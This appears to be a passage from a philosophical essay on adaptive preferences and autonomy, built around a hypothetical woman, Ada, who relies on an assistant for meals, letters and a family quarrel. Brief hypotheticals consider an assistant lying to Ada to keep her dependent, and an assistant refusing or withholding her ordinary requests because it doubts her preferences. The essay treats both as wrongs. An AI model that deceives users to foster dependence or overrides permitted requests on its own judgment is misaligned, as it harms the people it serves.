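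Autonomy also comes in degrees on this account. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference. A person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and then endorsing it.

Enoch discusses a man whom poverty and hardship have taught to settle for very little, but no one like Ada. He says that if the hardship was not an injustice, and the man has no inner conflict about his preferences, they may have no autonomy deficit at all. If that is right, it is hard to see why Ada's high expectations should be less autonomous than his low ones. Nobody violated her rights by offering to cook. It would make no difference if she underpaid her assistant, because the injustice typically has to be done to the person whose preference is in question.

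Some of Ada's requests could still be discounted. Enoch presents freedom from injustice as one of several conditions of autonomy, and he mentions false beliefs and inner conflict as other possible causes of reduced autonomy. If Ada asks the assistant to fill her evenings while wishing she were still someone who played the cello, her request is less fully her own than it would be without that wish.

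Somebody could also wrong Ada. Enoch suggests that if a person had lied to the teenager about her musical prospects, her permission to take away her instruments might not have full force. Similarly, an assistant might tell Ada that her letters were clumsy when they weren't, so that she would keep using it. Her later requests would then have an autonomy deficit, even if she was delighted with the assistant's letters.

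Such a deficit would bear directly on whether to help. Enoch thinks we have a reason to help a friend with even a somewhat ill-conceived project, because by helping we let him write his own life story. If injustice towards the friend shaped the project, that reason is weaker or missing. Enoch finds this more obvious than the parallel claim about leaving people alone, and Ada is asking for help. Her requests keep the weight that friends ordinarily give to one another's plans, even slightly foolish ones, unless there is a lie, an inner conflict or something similar.

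A critic could accept all this and appeal to well-being instead. Terlazzo argues that a preference can be good for someone after an experience has changed her, and still have been objectionable beforehand. This argument depends on how people change, not on whether anyone wronged them. It gives Ada's sister some reason to speak up before Ada hands over her letters to friends, but much less reason to discount what Ada wants five years later, when the change has happened.

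### Two objections from Pettigrew

Pettigrew agrees with Enoch that the history of a preference matters, but he doubts that injustice makes the difference. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who would rather fix his problems alone. He cannot stop street attacks or police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. If he could now end the homophobia on his own, he would still choose to do it with the others. Oppression closed off the option he wanted, and he stopped wanting it. Pettigrew thinks this satisfies Enoch's condition, but he hesitates to say that the man's choices are not autonomous.

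Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own. That may be true, but the answer then depends heavily on what counts as making a preference one's own, which Enoch says he has only begun to work out.

Another of Pettigrew's examples is closer to Ada. In an imaginary society, people believe that boys are innately wise, so nobody criticises or restricts them. Girls have plenty of freedom too, but adults correct them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's preferences lack autonomy, even though those preferences adapted to unequal treatment.

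The privileged men in this society turned out badly because they never faced obstacles, but Pettigrew calls their preferences non-adaptive. So a very easy upbringing can give people bad preferences that aren't adaptive. He adds that the society may also be unjust to the men, because it failed to give them the moral education they needed. Someone who grew up with everything done for her might have a similar complaint about the adults who raised her, but Ada doesn't, because she did most things for herself until recently.

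Pettigrew also thinks that Enoch's condition may be circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether its members get what they want. But satisfying preferences that are adaptive in the bad way doesn't count in a society's defence, so we first need to know which preferences those are. Enoch says they are the ones that injustice shaped, so to identify them we must already know whether the society is unjust.

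Pettigrew imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. The women become fairly altruistic and the men fairly self-centred, though neither to an irrational extent. Everyone then gets a role that satisfies the preferences the society has produced. If the preferences are fine, the society seems not to be oppressive, and if it is not oppressive, the preferences seem to be fine. But one could just as consistently assume that the society is oppressive and conclude that the preferences are not fine. Pettigrew worries that nothing settles which of these views is true, so more information about the society would not help.

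In Jayamma's case the circularity is easy to avoid. The kiln pays women less for heavier work, and we can call that unjust without first asking what she wants. Enoch expects we can often rely on clear injustices like this one. But an arrangement that gives a person everything she asks for may contain no such injustice. Suppose Ada's assistant is especially good at letters and plans, and over the years these become all she wants from life. She is completely satisfied. Whether the arrangement wrongs her seems to depend partly on whether those wants are still her own, and on Enoch's account that depends partly on whether the arrangement wrongs her.

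Ada's defenders cannot treat her satisfaction as proof that nobody has wronged her. But Enoch rules out defining an injustice by the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, so anyone who says the assistant wrongs Ada has to point to something other than damage to her autonomy, such as a lie or a design meant to keep her dependent.

### How the preference formed

Pettigrew (2026) asks which ways of forming a preference under unjust social pressure still allow the person to give valid consent. He gives several examples in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a short essay for the Blog of the American Philosophical Association.

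In one example, a guest admires an ornament and his host offers it to him. The host always wants others to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. If her preferences really are selfless, she won't slip up and invite punishment, as she might if she were pretending. Pettigrew thinks the guest does wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she hadn't offered it.

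Another example is Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society penalises childless people, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure until Holt agrees to have a child. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to what raising one involves. Games that had seemed dull and repetitive turn out to help the two of them bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective. He compares Holt with a woman in an example by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. The woman at first finds her daughter-in-law unrefined but, after thinking about her more carefully, finds her refreshingly simple.

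Pettigrew explains the difference by how much freedom a person has to make up her own mind, and what resources she has for doing so. The threat of punishment left the host very little freedom. Holt's society forced Holt into contact with parenthood but let Holt decide how to value it. This also helps specify Enoch's "appropriate way". The kidnapper put his victim in a room with a piano, but the victim decided for himself that he loved playing it.

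Ada's requests differ in how much attention she has given them. She knew what cooking was like when she gave it up, and she tastes the alternative every evening. She also wants the assistant to deal with her sister, but the more it works out what her sister wants, the less Ada has to think about someone she used to know well. Here her comfort has the opposite effect from the pressure on Holt, which made Holt look closely at something Holt had avoided.

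Pettigrew's account does not count against her. He uses attention to explain how a preference can support consent despite unjust pressure. He does not say that an inattentive preference fails to support consent without such pressure, and he notes that people form some preferences by copying others rather thoughtlessly. He finds it natural to think that the pressure has to be strong, social and unjust, but he leaves open why it must be all three and what to say about pressure from a just society.

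Ada's case falls into that gap, if ease counts as pressure. A critic would have to show that convenience can limit someone's freedom to make up her mind as much as punishment does. So far Ada still has plenty of that freedom, since she could ring her sister tonight and nobody would punish her for it.

### Offering more and giving less

Even if comfort had distorted Ada's preferences as badly as the kiln distorted Jayamma's, acting on that judgment would leave Ada with less choice. Jayamma could turn down an offer of equal pay, but Ada would have no say in a refusal to write her apology.

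Enoch also warns that some people who seem to have adaptive preferences are really making the best of bad options, and that taking away their best option without improving the others adds insult to injury. It is often very hard to tell the two cases apart, and Enoch notes that finding out may require a morally unacceptable inquiry. An assistant that insisted on knowing why Ada avoids her sister before it would write anything would be prying more than most friends would.

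The table below compares the harm from acting on a mistaken doubt about a preference with the harm from ignoring a correct one. The harm values are invented and have no particular unit. Acting on the doubt does less expected harm than ignoring it only if the helper's confidence that the preference is distorted exceeds the figure in the last column. That figure is the harm from acting on a mistaken doubt divided by the sum of the two harms. The calculation assumes that acting works whenever the doubt is correct.

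| What the helper does | Cost of doing it if the preference is sound | Cost of not doing it if the preference is distorted | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers Jayamma equal pay | 1 (she has to say no) | 10 (she stays underpaid) | 9% |
| Refuses to write Ada's apology | 5 (she loses help she had good reason to want) | 2 (she gets less practice at making up) | 71% |
| Asks Ada to write the first line, but writes it all if she declines | 1 (a small nuisance) | 2 (she gets less practice at making up) | 33% |

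On these figures, the offer to Jayamma is worth making even if there is only a one in ten chance that she has adapted, while refusing Ada requires a better than seven in ten chance that her preference is distorted. These percentages depend only on the ratio between the two harms. For the refusal to need as little evidence as the offer, writing the letter would have to harm Ada ten times as much if her preference is distorted as refusing it would if her preference is sound. A single letter is very unlikely to do that much harm. Years of letters might, but then the table must also include the harm from years of refusals.

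The best reply is that these differences come from the remedies and have little to do with comfort or deprivation. Some remedies for oppression are impossible to decline. Enoch discusses Mormon polygamy, which Mill condemned but thought the state should not forcibly end, because the women entered into it voluntarily. A ban would take an option away from those women, just as a refusal takes one from Ada. The table's last row shows that a helper can act on a doubt about Ada while leaving the decision to her, so a critic can keep the diagnosis without refusing her request.

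This reply is right, but an offer that people can decline may fail with those whose preferences are most distorted. Jayamma might turn down equal pay because she has adapted to unequal pay, and the women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water only after a government programme had taught them what they lacked. Ada might decline to write the first line for the same reason she asked for the letter. If asking her works only half the time, it prevents a loss of 1 on average instead of 2, and the confidence needed rises from 33% to 50%.

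How much a refusal harms Ada also depends on where else she can get help. She can write the apology herself or ask another assistant, so the harm from a single refusal may be less than 5. But if another assistant writes the apology, the refusal doesn't give her any practice either. If every assistant followed the same rule, she couldn't get the help anywhere, and 5 might be too low.

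## The case that the wish for difficulty is itself an adaptive preference

Ada's uncle Martin disapproves of her assistant and would turn one down himself. He grew up in a house where everyone washed clothes by hand, chopped wood and wrote their own letters, and he thinks it did him good. But nobody in that house could have avoided the chores, and Martin may have decided that an easy life was not worth having because he had no chance of one, just as the fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. If Ada's wish for help is suspect because her comfortable life shaped it, Martin's wish for difficulty may be suspect for the same kind of reason.

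### Cholbi on the desire to work

Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, makes a similar argument about employment. He starts from predictions that automation and other trends will leave far fewer jobs, in which case governments would struggle to provide work for everyone who wanted it and would have to decide how hard to try. Governments usually have good reason to help people get what they want, but Cholbi argues that they have less reason to satisfy the desire to work, because people formed it under unjust conditions that made not working almost impossible.

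He does not rely on any one theory of justice. He points out that 40% of Americans in poverty work full time, so even a full-time job may not pay enough to live on. Employers watch their staff, test them for drugs and sometimes penalise them for their politics. Workers put up with this because few people can live decently without a job. He accepts that some workers, such as skilled or unionised ones, may get fair terms.

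Like Enoch, Cholbi objects to a preference only if injustice helped to produce it. But people in an unjust society also form preferences for reasons unrelated to the injustice, so he proposes two signs that injustice helped to produce a preference. He calls them unthinkability and underdetermination.

Cholbi thinks the fox was right to give up on the grapes and wrong only to decide, without evidence, that they were sour. The fox had at least tried to reach the grapes, whereas most real people never try for the option at all. An option is unthinkable for someone who knows it exists but does not see it as an option for her. A woman in a society that keeps women out of universities knows that men go to them, but she may grow up feeling that university is not for her. Cholbi thinks most people in rich countries feel the same way about a life without work. They know that some people don't work,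 but they regard them as deviant, and they talk about exercise, marriage and parenting as if these were work too.

Underdetermination is a mismatch between someone's opinion of a whole and her opinions of its parts. If a friend complained about the food, the service and the prices at a restaurant but insisted on eating there every week, you would suspect that something other than the restaurant explained why she went. Cholbi thinks people talk about work this way, and that only strong social conditioning could make them do so.

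His evidence for unthinkability consists mostly of observations about culture and about welfare systems that require people to look for jobs. He also mentions that lottery winners and retired people often go on working with almost no need for the money, which is awkward for his view. He takes this to show how entrenched the desire to work is, but it could equally show that work gives them something they would miss. They can afford to stop, and presumably some of them have thought about it.

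### What the surveys found

Cholbi supports the claim of underdetermination with a 2008 American survey. He reports that 51% of workers were satisfied with their jobs, while fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six features of them. As he states it, the comparison is unfair, because a worker who was somewhat satisfied with everything would count as satisfied with his job but not with any feature of it. Jenkins, Kopicki and colleagues, who ran the survey, report in *The Anxious American Worker* (2008) that 91% of workers, not 51%, were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, including 53% who were very satisfied.

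| | Very satisfied | Very or somewhat satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job overall | 53% | 91% | 5% |
| Hours | 46% | 83% | 13% |
| Education and training | 40% | 67% | 16% |
| Health and medical benefits | 35% | 62% | 24% |
| Retirement and pension plans | 31% | 62% | 21% |
| Likely retirement age | 29% | 61% | 24% |
| Income | 28% | 74% | 20% |

By either measure, more workers were satisfied with their jobs than with any one feature, so Cholbi does have a gap to explain. But a clear majority were satisfied with each feature, and no more than 24% were dissatisfied with any one feature. Few of these workers can have liked their jobs while disliking most of these features.

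The gap may not involve a mismatch in any one person's mind, either. If one worker cares mainly about hours, another about pay and a third about training, and each is very satisfied with the feature he cares about most, all three could be very satisfied with their jobs even though only one in three is very satisfied with any given feature. To find underdetermination, a researcher would have to compare each worker's overall opinion of his job with his opinions of its features, weighted by how much each feature matters to him.

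The six features also leave out the work itself. A carpenter may be lukewarm about his pension, pay and medical cover and still be right to like his job, because he loves making tables. Jenkins and colleagues summarise the mood of American workers by citing a book called *Love the Work, Hate the Job*. Other answers in their survey cast doubt on the claim that workers cannot imagine working less. Half said they got more satisfaction from leisure than from work, while 30% said the opposite, and a third wanted shorter hours. But someone who wants shorter hours may still be unable to imagine never working again.

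Cholbi also uses a 2015 survey by RAND, a research organisation. He describes the respondents as over 3,000 workers, though CBIA's *New Report Sheds Light on State of the American Workplace* gives the sample as 3,066 adults, not all of whom had jobs. About two-thirds of workers reported a mismatch between the working conditions they wanted and those they had, yet four in five found their work meaningful. According to Harvard Medical School's *Burnout, American Style*, the two-thirds includes anyone with "some degree of mismatch", and nearly half of workers worked longer hours than they wanted. A nurse who finds her work meaningful but would like fewer night shifts could consistently give both answers.

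*Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2017), the survey's own report, calls the American workplace very physically and emotionally taxing. Cholbi repeats this but leaves out the report's more favourable findings that workers seem to have some autonomy, most feel confident in their skills and many get support from the people they work with. Such findings help explain why people might find a taxing job meaningful.

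### Whether a whole can be worth more than its parts

People can value a whole for something that isn't on a list of its parts. The friend who keeps going back to a bad restaurant, for example, may have met his wife there. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, list several things that people get from work besides money, including social connections, identity and meaning. The 2008 survey didn't collect ratings of any of these.

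A defender of Cholbi could reply that people can find friends and meaning outside work, and that only conditioning makes them look for these things in a job. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* that people who no longer had to work could get income, excellence, community and meaning in other ways. They make an exception for contributing to society, because they define work, paid or unpaid, as activity that meets other people's needs. On that definition, someone who wants to be useful to others wants to work, and a hobby that helps nobody else won't replace it. But they also suggest that contributing may matter less once machines meet most needs.

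So the surveys give little reason to think the desire to work is irrational. Cholbi may still be right that many people have never seriously considered a life without a job, and if so, their desire is weaker evidence of what would be good for them.

### Applying the signs to Martin and Ada

Martin has never lived with an assistant. When he tries to picture it, he says that having other people write your letters is for the rich, not people like him. Ada knows what it is like to live without one. His preference is therefore more suspect than hers by the sign of unthinkability. The result would differ for a niece who had grown up with assistants and an uncle who had used one for a year before giving it up.

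Martin also does worse than Ada on underdetermination. He praises his childhood chores in general, but if you ask about them one by one, he remembers that the water was freezing, the axe was blunt and he hated writing thank-you letters. Ada likes the meals, the letters and the arrangement as a whole. Martin can defend himself as the carpenter would, by naming something the list leaves out. Perhaps he enjoyed working alongside his brothers and knowing that the family needed him. That is a good defence of working with people who need you, but it gives Ada no reason to write her official letters alone.

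Martin's opinion of Ada's life doesn't match his opinions of its parts. He admits that the assistant cooks well, that official letters are dull and that go-betweens can be useful in a quarrel, yet he thinks the whole arrangement is bad for her. If we suspect a worker's opinion of his job because it is higher than his opinions of its parts, we should also suspect Martin's opinion of Ada's life because it is lower. He could answer that some harms only show up over time, as when someone who never writes to her sister forgets how to talk to her. That might be true, but he needs evidence for it.

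Mill's argument about lost abilities also applies to Martin. Just as Ada may have lost some of her ability to enjoy the cello, Martin may never have learned to enjoy a free evening, because he has rarely had one.

Korinek and Juelfs allow that people can overvalue or undervalue work. One of their examples is a hard-working man who tells himself that work is critical to his happiness, when he would be happier spending more time with his family. Another is a lonely man who lets his days drift by and would be happier with a job that gave him company and a regular schedule. Their economic model applies the same formula to both men. If we ignore effects on other people, the ideal subsidy for an extra hour of work is the value of that hour to the worker, apart from pay, minus the value he thinks it has. Suppose the company and routine are worth $6 an hour to the lonely man, but he thinks they are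 worth $2. The ideal subsidy is then $4 an hour. If he thinks they are worth $6 and they are really worth $2, the ideal policy is a tax of $4 an hour. A government cannot use the formula to find out which mistake a person is making, and Korinek and Juelfs warn that society may find it hard to agree on this.

Martin might object that Cholbi treats a preference as suspect only if injustice shaped it, and that his own childhood was hard but not unjust. But then Ada's wish for help isn't suspect in Cholbi's sense either, since nobody has wronged her. To criticise her wish, Martin has to say that circumstances can make a preference unreliable without any injustice, and that would apply to his wish for difficulty too.

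This symmetry weakens Martin's case for refusing Ada. They disagree about how she should live, and she has a claim to decide that even if her preferences are no more reliable than his. But the symmetry does not show that she is right. If both preferences are poor evidence, Martin can still argue from something other than what he likes, such as what happens to people who have a lot of help.

The argument also does not apply to every wish for difficulty. Many people run marathons or learn the violin when they could do something easier. If Martin now has central heating and still chops wood because he enjoys it, his preference passes Elster's test, since he is free to stop.

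### The reversal test

Perhaps Martin just thinks Ada has enough help already, and doesn't want her to suffer as he did. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a test for status quo bias in opinions like this. They define the bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

"The Reversal Test" cites a study of electricity customers in California as evidence of status quo bias. Researchers asked two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and only 5.8% chose the more expensive, more reliable service. Most people in both groups preferred what they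 were used to, so at least some of them were probably not choosing on the merits.

Bostrom and Ord apply their test to proposals to raise human intelligence. Many people think that this would have bad results overall, and most of them would also think it bad to lower intelligence. Anyone who thinks both must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a coincidence, since few of the values a quantity can have are better than their neighbours on both sides. Someone who rejects both changes therefore needs to explain why the present level is better, and if she can't, Bostrom and Ord think we should suspect status quo bias.

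Suppose Ada's assistant does ten hours of chores a week, and she asks for fifteen. Martin says fifteen would be bad for her. Under the test, he must say whether five would be better. If he says yes, he passes, but he then has to defend the stronger claim that she already gets too much help. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in this way. He opposes the genetic enhancement of children, and he seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

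If Martin says that five hours of help would also be worse than ten, he has to explain what is special about ten. He can't just say that ten is normal, because by that reasoning he would have defended five a year ago, when Ada had five, and would defend fifteen next year if she gets fifteen.

He may have a good explanation, because an hour of help with laundry is different from an hour of help with a quarrel. He could say that Ada should have as much help as she likes with laundry and much less with her sister. He would then be recommending a change in each kind of help, even if the total stayed at ten hours. This is better than defending the total, but he still has to explain why help with her sister is bad for her.

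The test reveals little about Ada, who wants more help. Bostrom and Ord note that people who favour a change might be biased towards the new, but their test cannot detect that bias. A friend could ask Ada where she would stop, for instance whether she would send the assistant to her sister's birthday in her place. If she can't say why that would be too much, she may not have thought about her requests any more carefully than Martin has about his objections.

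### Replies from transition costs and evolved needs

Martin could admit that ten hours isn't ideal and still oppose a change because changing has drawbacks of its own. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be better off with metric units but could lose more by switching than it gained. More help could cause problems for Ada too. Her sister might be hurt to learn who wrote the apology, and Ada might not know what to do with her free evenings. On a larger scale, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) discusses the existential challenges of a transitional era in which AI takes over people's jobs. Because of such challenges, Cholbi wants a "soft landing" with shorter working weeks and earlier retirement, so that people can reconsider their preferences after encountering alternatives, as Khader suggests.

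Bostrom and Ord answer that people bear the burdens of a transition once, while the benefits can last. Ada may need only a month to find something to do with her evenings. These burdens are also a reason to keep whatever a person is used to, so once Ada has had fifteen hours of help for a few years, they become a reason not to take any of it away.

The reply from evolved needs is that some things are at the right level because evolution put them there. We have no reason to want larger or smaller hearts, because people with hearts of the wrong size tended to die. Martin could say that people evolved to need effort and an easy life leaves that need unmet. Bostrom and Ord accept such arguments only under strict conditions. The trait must do the same job now as it did for our ancestors, with the same trade-offs. Evolution must have had time to find the best level, and what helped our ancestors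 to reproduce must also be what makes our lives go well. Our taste for sugar fails these conditions, because it evolved when food was scarce and is bad for people who can easily buy chocolate.

An evolved need for effort, if people have one, can't show that ten hours of help is the right amount, since our ancestors had no washing machines or assistants. It might show that everyone needs some exertion, which Ada could get by running or practising the cello. The sugar example could also count against her. If people evolved to save effort whenever they could because food was scarce, her wish for ease may be as poor a guide to what is good for her as a sweet tooth is. Both evolutionary explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence about how people fare when they have more help.

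The test has other limits. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of giving the explanation it requires. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include a best one. Martin therefore has more to explain if he objects to one extra hour of help than if he objects to Ada handing over her whole life, even though she could hand it over an hour at a time.

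Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which already takes transition costs and evolved needs into account. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and that a permanent gene therapy can offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. They conclude that taking the therapy would probably have been good even if there had never been any poison.

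Suppose Ada breaks her wrist, so that writing to her sister takes twice the effort. Even Martin would let the assistant help until writing took no more effort than before. When the wrist heals, keeping the help would make the letters easier than they had ever been. If it would be silly to give up the help then, it would probably have been good for her to have it before the injury. That seems right for official letters. But many people would say that she should start writing to her sister herself again, just as a physiotherapist would tell her to start using the wrist. People who keep the gene therapy keep an ability, whereas Ada may lose one if she keeps the help. Martin's view can pass even this test if help makes people worse at dealing with their sisters, but his fondness for writing letters is not evidence that it does.

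## The case that a preference's origin gives no reason to discount it

So far, both Ada's wish for help and Martin's wish for difficulty have seemed suspect because of how they formed. Some philosophers think a preference's origin gives no reason to discount it. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are bad.

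The teenager who turned from composing to philosophy fits this view, because she adapted but there is nothing wrong with what she wants. A different woman at Jayamma's kiln might always have been able to take better-paid work, but accept low pay because a preacher convinced her that women deserve less. She hasn't adapted to a lack of options, but her acceptance doesn't justify the kiln's wages any more than Jayamma's does. The wages are unfair to both women, however their preferences formed.

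If Dorsey is right, Ada's critics should name the harm directly. They could object that she is forgetting how to talk to her sister, if that is true, but saying that she only wants more help because she got used to it is not an objection.

But Dorsey's claim is about what makes a preference bad, and a preference's origin can also be a warning sign that it is bad. A thermometer's position above a radiator is a reason to doubt its reading, even though the reading may be correct. Ada's history might similarly be a reason to check her request. That depends on how often people with her history ask for things that are bad for them, which we can't learn by analyzing the concept of adaptation.

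### Sensible choices among bad options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that most of the women in these examples have adapted their preferences. She holds that preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it after due thought and with all the relevant information. She gives her own diet as an example. She has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter and no longer craves cheese, but she still prefers it to tofu, because she would go back to it if it stopped making her gain weight.

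Baber thinks Jayamma is in the same position. Jayamma saw what happened to other women like her, concluded that she had no chance of a better job, and didn't let it upset her. She would take one if she could. Vasanti's first choice had always been a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to living on the street, where she expected to end up if she left. She was wrong, because her family took her back.

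Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, several hostages grew attached to their captors, and one begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Baber thinks such changes are rare, and that we can recognise them by whether people take a better option when it comes within reach, as Vasanti did and the hostages did not.

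Ada may also be making the best of a bad situation. If every conversation with her sister ends in shouting, an apology from the assistant may be the least bad way to make peace. She then needs a better option, such as a mutual friend who will sit down with them both. If her sister rings and warmly suggests lunch, and Ada goes, she probably wanted to see her sister all along. If she instead asks the assistant to make an excuse, her preference may really have changed.

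But Baber's account protects Ada less than it seems to. If real preferences are fully informed ones, Ada's request shows only what she thinks will satisfy hers. An assistant that believed it knew better could claim that she would "really" prefer to write to her sister herself. Baber fairly complains that Nussbaum speculates about Jayamma's thoughts, but Baber is also guessing when she says confidently that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job, since she cites no case of anyone offering Jayamma one.

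### Wanting what you can get

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defends adaptation itself, as distinct from other changes that people confuse with it. Someone may still want a thing but think it wrong to act on the desire. She may give up because she has learned that nothing she does helps, or that her wishes don't count, which is how Breakey understands Vasanti. She may decide without evidence that what she can't have is worthless, a fault Enoch also finds in adapting. Or she may work herself into a disgust that disappears when the thing becomes available.

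Ceasing to want something because wanting it makes you unhappy is different from all of these. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and thinks it is the only kind that is justified. It spares people disappointment and fear, and often makes them think about what is worth having. It also gives them more control over their lives, since nobody can rule them by withholding what they no longer want.

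Breakey thinks desires can reasonably grow in the same way, as people let themselves want something more when they have good grounds to expect it. This describes much of Ada's history, because she could count on the assistant and came to want what it offered. But Breakey does not discuss how people's aspirations keep expanding, so his defence does not extend to every new request.

His argument about control also gives Ada a reason for caution. He quotes the Stoic Epictetus, who warned that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. A woman who wants somebody else to manage her sister needs that person to stay available at a price she can afford, which is less within her control than having the stove and groceries she needs to enjoy her own cooking. A friend might reasonably point this out to Ada, but it doesn't make her present request unsound, since for now she can get what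 she asks for.

Breakey argues that such preferences give the person herself good reasons to act, and that they count when she consents to something that happens to her. But they don't show what opportunities other people should have. It may suit Ada never to cook again, but that is no reason to stop teaching her niece to cook.

### Whether Ada stands by her request

Breakey draws on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, and that this matters more than how she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her through years of tennis practice because they hoped to get rich. She is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

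Most of Ada's requests would probably pass this test. If someone asks whether she stands by her wish not to cook, she will say yes and mean it. But suppose she thinks about the apology and says she hates being someone who can't write to her own sister. She has disowned the wish behind her request, so Bruckner's defence no longer applies. The assistant could give the request less weight based on her opinion of how she should live rather than its own.

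A lot depends on how much reflection the test requires. A quick "yes, of course" over dinner is too little, but nobody could examine every alternative to every wish. A person can also disown a wish without withdrawing the request. Ada may hate needing the letter and still need it by Friday. Her dislike of needing it is a reason to offer to help her write it herself, but a much weaker reason to leave her without one.

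### Trusting people who know what it is like

In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon writes that growing evidence suggests disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Researchers call this the "disability paradox" because it surprises so many non-disabled people. One explanation is that disabled people have merely adapted to a misfortune. Begon quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who objects that such explanations, when misapplied, "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". If an observer assumes that disability is a tragedy and attributes every report of a good life to adaptation, nothing disabled people say about their lives can change his mind.

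Martin could make the same mistake about Ada. If she complained about the assistant, he would say he had been right. If he also treats her contentment as a sign of how badly it has affected her, nothing she says can count in her favour, even though she knows both ways of living and he has tried only one.

Ada does not belong to a group that others have long refused to believe, so ignoring her would not add to an existing injustice. But a disabled person might ask an assistant for the same help with meals and letters. A helper that gave less weight to requests from anyone used to being helped would do the most harm to people who can't manage without help.

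Begon replies that misuse of the concept of adaptive preference is no reason to abandon it, since contented people can still be oppressed. She recommends asking what a preference is meant to be evidence of, because a person can judge her own well-being reliably but judge poorly what she is owed as a matter of justice, or the other way round.

### Von Weizsäcker's result

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares free choices to votes. A vote counts no matter what caused the voter to cast it, and he thinks a free society should treat other choices people make within their rights the same way. This is a strong reason not to use the origin of Ada's wishes as grounds for overriding them. But an official can count a vote without thinking it wise, so the comparison leaves open whether Ada's request is good evidence of what is good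 for her.

Von Weizsäcker also wanted economists to be able to say when people become better off. This is difficult if what people have affects what they want. He compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table.

His solution uses "adaptive" in a different sense, for preferences attached to a person's present position. A person's preferences are attached if, whenever she prefers another arrangement to the one she is used to, she would still prefer it once she was used to it. For example, if someone in Berlin with attached preferences would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. Preferences that never change also meet this definition.

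Von Weizsäcker then considers chains of voluntary improvements. At each step, the person moves to something she prefers to what she has, judging by her tastes before the move. He proved that if her preferences are attached and meet some further conditions, no such chain can bring her back to where she started. He also proved a converse. Suppose that no chain returns to its starting point, and that what she ends up buying at given prices doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then her preferences are attached, and there is a fixed ranking of everything she could have. One thing ranks above another exactly when a chain of improvements leads from the second to the first.

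The further conditions are easy to overlook. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, summarises the result as an "if and only if" between attached preferences and chains that never come back. But his 2013 paper includes a counterexample with three options:

| What she is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
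| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

This person happily moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. After each move she prefers her new position to the one she left, so her preferences are attached and she never regrets a step. If every move cost her $10, she would end up back at A with $30 less.

To rule this out, he assumes that having more of everything is always better, and that small changes in goods or tastes don't suddenly reverse a preference. He also restricts how a person's trade-offs between goods can differ as her tastes change. In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he assumed outright that chains never return to their starting point, and derived the ranking from that assumption. He noted there that he couldn't directly extend his theorem to goods that come only in whole units. The assistant either writes Ada's apology or doesn't,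 so the theorem may not apply to her.

### Three steps with numbers

Von Weizsäcker also gives a simpler proof, which works for separate options like Ada's. It assumes that we can score how good each arrangement is for her, and that each arrangement scores highest when she is used to it. In the invented scores below, each row shows how Ada rates the four arrangements when she is used to the one on the left.

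| What Ada is used to | No help | Meals | Meals and letters | Meals, letters and her sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Meals | 8 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Meals and letters | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Meals, letters and her sister | 3 | 7 | 12 | 16 |

Ada starts with no help, which she scores at 10. She scores help with meals at 11, so she asks for it, and once she is used to it she scores it at 12. Adding help with letters scores 13, so she asks for that too, and the score later rises to 14. Handing over her dealings with her sister scores 15, and later 16. She chooses every step and, after each one, prefers her new arrangement to all the earlier ones, so she has no regrets.

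The proof uses the scores 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. Each move raises the score, and getting used to the result never lowers it, so she can't come back to the beginning, where the score was 10.

At the start, though, she scored the final arrangement at only 4. If the assistant had offered to take over her meals, her letters and her sister all at once, she would have refused.

### Whether she is better off or only different

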